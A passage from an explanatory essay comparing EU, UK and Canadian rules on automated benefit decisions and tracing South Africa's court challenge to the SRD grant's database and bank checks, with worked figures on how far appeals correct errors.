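The GDPR also lets people see their personal data and have errors corrected, whether or not the decision was automated. An organisation normally has a month to answer, or two more months if the request is complex. Governments may restrict these rights by law for purposes such as investigating crime, which could limit what someone suspected of benefit fraud can see. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

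### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act does cover decisions that an official signs, but it covers less software. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so the Act would probably not apply to a tool like the Australian aged-care algorithm. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits.

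Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The official overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 14 gives the official these powers but does not entitle a claimant to ask the official to use them. Under Article 27, a public body must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must describe its arrangements for oversight and complaints. Article 26 requires the body to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

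Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can use it even if an official judged her case, but it does not entitle her to a new decision.

Claimants will have to wait for most of this. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply to the listed high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Those sections include Articles 14, 26 and 27. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030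 to make older systems comply.

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A claimant who asked for an explanation in December 2026 might first have to argue that she was already entitled to one.

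### Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions, in force since February 2026, that let organisations make significant decisions by solely automated means in most circumstances. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also apply to decisions that a law authorises, so a British benefits claimant has a more explicit right to a human reviewer than Article 22 gives a claimant in the EU.

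A decision is solely automated under the British Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The safeguards should therefore still apply when a caseworker approves every flag without reading the file. They probably do not apply if she reads the file and then follows a misleading score, though the claimant may be no better off than if she had not read it.

Canada's 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions about people, so it applies even when an official signs the decision. Departments must publish an assessment of a system's impact, give notice that they use it, and explain how and why it led to a decision. The requirements become stricter as the impact rises from level I to level IV, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

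Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision, but the Directive creates no new way to appeal. It is an internal government policy, not an Act of Parliament, so a claimant may find it hard to enforce. It does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare and child-protection services.

| What the claimant needs | GDPR (EU) | AI Act (EU) | Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Directive (Canada) |
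|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, varying with impact |
| Specific reasons | Yes, if solely automated | Partly, under Article 86 | Partly | Yes, varying with impact |
| Access to data | Yes | No | Yes, under existing data law | No, but privacy law gives access |
| Reviewer with power | Depends on national law for most benefit decisions | No | Yes, if solely automated | Only through existing appeals |
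| Remedy in time | No fixed deadline | No | No fixed deadline | No |
| Covers decisions an official signs | Only if the official draws strongly on the output | Yes | Only if the official's part is not meaningful | Yes |

The broadest laws in the table give claimants little power to change a result. The British law gives them the most, but it stops applying once an official plays a meaningful part in the decision. No law in the table keeps a claimant's payments going while she waits. Ordinary benefits law often fills some of these gaps, since it usually lets people appeal whether or not a computer was involved. But such an appeal may cover only the individual refusal and not the software.

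### South Africa's relief grant

About 8 million South Africans receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month. The government introduced it in May 2020 to help unemployed adults through the pandemic, and it is now open to people aged 18 to 59 with less than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks claims with fixed rules rather than a predictive model. The process, which Twala (2025), a High Court judge in Pretoria, described in his judgment, works as follows:

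1. The applicant fills in an online form. Regulations introduced in April 2022 allow no other way to apply.
2. SASSA's software checks whether she appears in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
3. It also checks her bank account. If more than R624 came in that month, she does not qualify, whatever the money was for.
4. If the bank and the databases give different answers, the bank's answer prevails.
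5. She has 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but she may not submit any evidence that was not in her application.

Suppose a woman with no income lets a neighbour use her account to receive R700 for a funeral. The software counts the R700 as her income and refuses the grant. She has a letter from the neighbour, but the tribunal cannot consider it because she did not submit it with her application. She could not have done so, because the form does not let people upload extra documents.

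Approvals for a South African social grant fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the new digital process. The regulations that introduced this process also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the process cannot explain the whole fall. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year, after the civil society organisation Black Sash took the government to court.

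In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system itself. Twala ruled for them on 23 January 2025, relying mainly on the constitutional rights to social assistance and equality. He found that the online-only application process excluded many of the people the grant was for. The government had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone from their chief, which he dismissed as irrelevant.

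Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People still appeared in them after they had lost a job or finished studying, and Twala called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. SASSA's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument. Twala held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money the person has a legal right to. Under these definitions, an occasional gift, a loan or R700 from a neighbour does not count as income or financial support.

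Twala did not object to automation itself. He agreed that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, and he upheld the form's questions about how applicants support themselves. But he concluded that the government had kept using faulty checks to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

These figures do not prove that the government deliberately excluded people, since a government short of money might also neglect errors that happen to reduce its costs. The effect on political autonomy is much the same in either case, because faulty checks ration grants without anyone having to defend who loses them. If the country can afford only 10.5 million grants, ministers can instead propose a lower income limit and defend it in public.

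The order struck down the database and bank checks, allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices, and removed the ban on new evidence in appeals. Twala also ordered the government to produce plans to pay approved applicants on time and to raise the value of the grant. The government asked for about two years to fix the problems, but he gave it four months to produce the plans because the case concerned people who did not know where their next meal would come from.

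### The appeal

In March 2025, the government got permission to appeal the judgment, as GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The National Treasury told the judges that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. One judge asked whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online.

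*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Herman van Eeden, for the Department of Social Development, said staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop if the court made the department redesign it. He also said that SASSA gives unsuccessful applicants its reasons, and that they can correct the relevant database before the tribunal checks it again. Correcting a database would help someone whose tax record is out of date, but not the woman with her neighbour's R700, because her bank record is accurate.

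Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, said that the system receives a million appeals a month and refuses 99% of them, which he called a "massive red flag". This refusal rate is weak evidence that most of the original decisions were right, because an appeal that barred new evidence and repeated the same checks would usually produce the same result even when the original decision was wrong.

Brickhill also said that as many as 33% of applicants may be wrongly excluded. The campaigners had given the High Court a similar estimate from an October 2021 report, which put the false rejection rate at 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The report predates the April 2022 regulations, so its figure cannot be used as the current error rate. Nobody in the case seems to have produced a better estimate, although SASSA could measure the rate by investigating a random sample of refusals.

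The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires "individualised, intelligible reasons". If the judges agree, they could set a standard for other automated decisions in South Africa.

The court had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but the Treasury insisted that a permanent replacement wait for the ruling. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends an order like Twala's, so the campaigners have won their case but have not yet changed the system. Brickhill told the judges in August that people still could not walk into any SASSA office and get help to apply.

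### Individual appeals or a new rule?

At the hypothetical benefit agency, 1,960 honest people were still without their payments after a half-hour review of each flag. If one in ten of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, 196 people get their money back and 1,764 errors remain. If half of them appeal, 980 errors remain. In either case, the agency could truthfully say it had corrected every error people reported.

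Appeals can also make the remaining errors more unequal. In the earlier example of biased reviewers, 700 of the 1,960 people belonged to travelling families. Suppose only 14 of them appeal, because they move often and distrust officials, while 182 of the other 1,260 do, so the total is still 196. Before the appeals, an honest traveller was about 27 times as likely as anyone else to have a mistaken flag, and afterwards is about 31 times as likely.

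A court order requiring the agency to telephone people before suspending their payments could do much more. If the calls worked as well as assumed earlier, only 245 honest people would lose their payments. The others would not need to know the law, find a lawyer or write a letter.

But such orders take years. The South African campaigners went to court in July 2023 and were still waiting more than three years later. If the benefit agency screened the same number of claims every year, 5,292 mistakes would go uncorrected during a three-year case, even if one in ten people appealed successfully. The cleaner could not wait that long. A court can reduce the harm by ordering an agency to keep paying people during the case, but may hesitate if the money would be hard to recover.

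Judges also know less than an agency about how to run a benefits system. Twala struck down both automated checks without designing a replacement, which left SASSA with the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. The Treasury argued that without the bank check almost anyone could get the grant. The campaigners had proposed an alternative order requiring SASSA to ignore the bank results until it satisfied the court that it had fixed the faults. Such an order gives an agency a reason to repair its software and leaves the technical work to people who understand it.

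Individual appeals remain necessary even after a system improves, because the 245 people the telephone calls did not clear would still need someone to examine their cases. Appeals also provide evidence for wider reform, but this helps only if the government acts on it. Australia's government did not act when tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging.

Legislators could close this gap by requiring an agency to look for similar cases whenever an appeal reveals a fault that may affect others. Software makes this easier than it was with paper files. Once the cleaner has shown that the payroll matching counts a renamed company twice, the agency can search its records for every suspended claimant with the same problem and restore their payments without waiting for them to complain. A predictive model's errors are harder to group, because the model may flag an honest person for a combination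 of facts that nobody else shares. But if nearly all appeals against the model succeed, the agency has good reason to stop suspending people based on its flags and to recheck the 1,764 who did not appeal.
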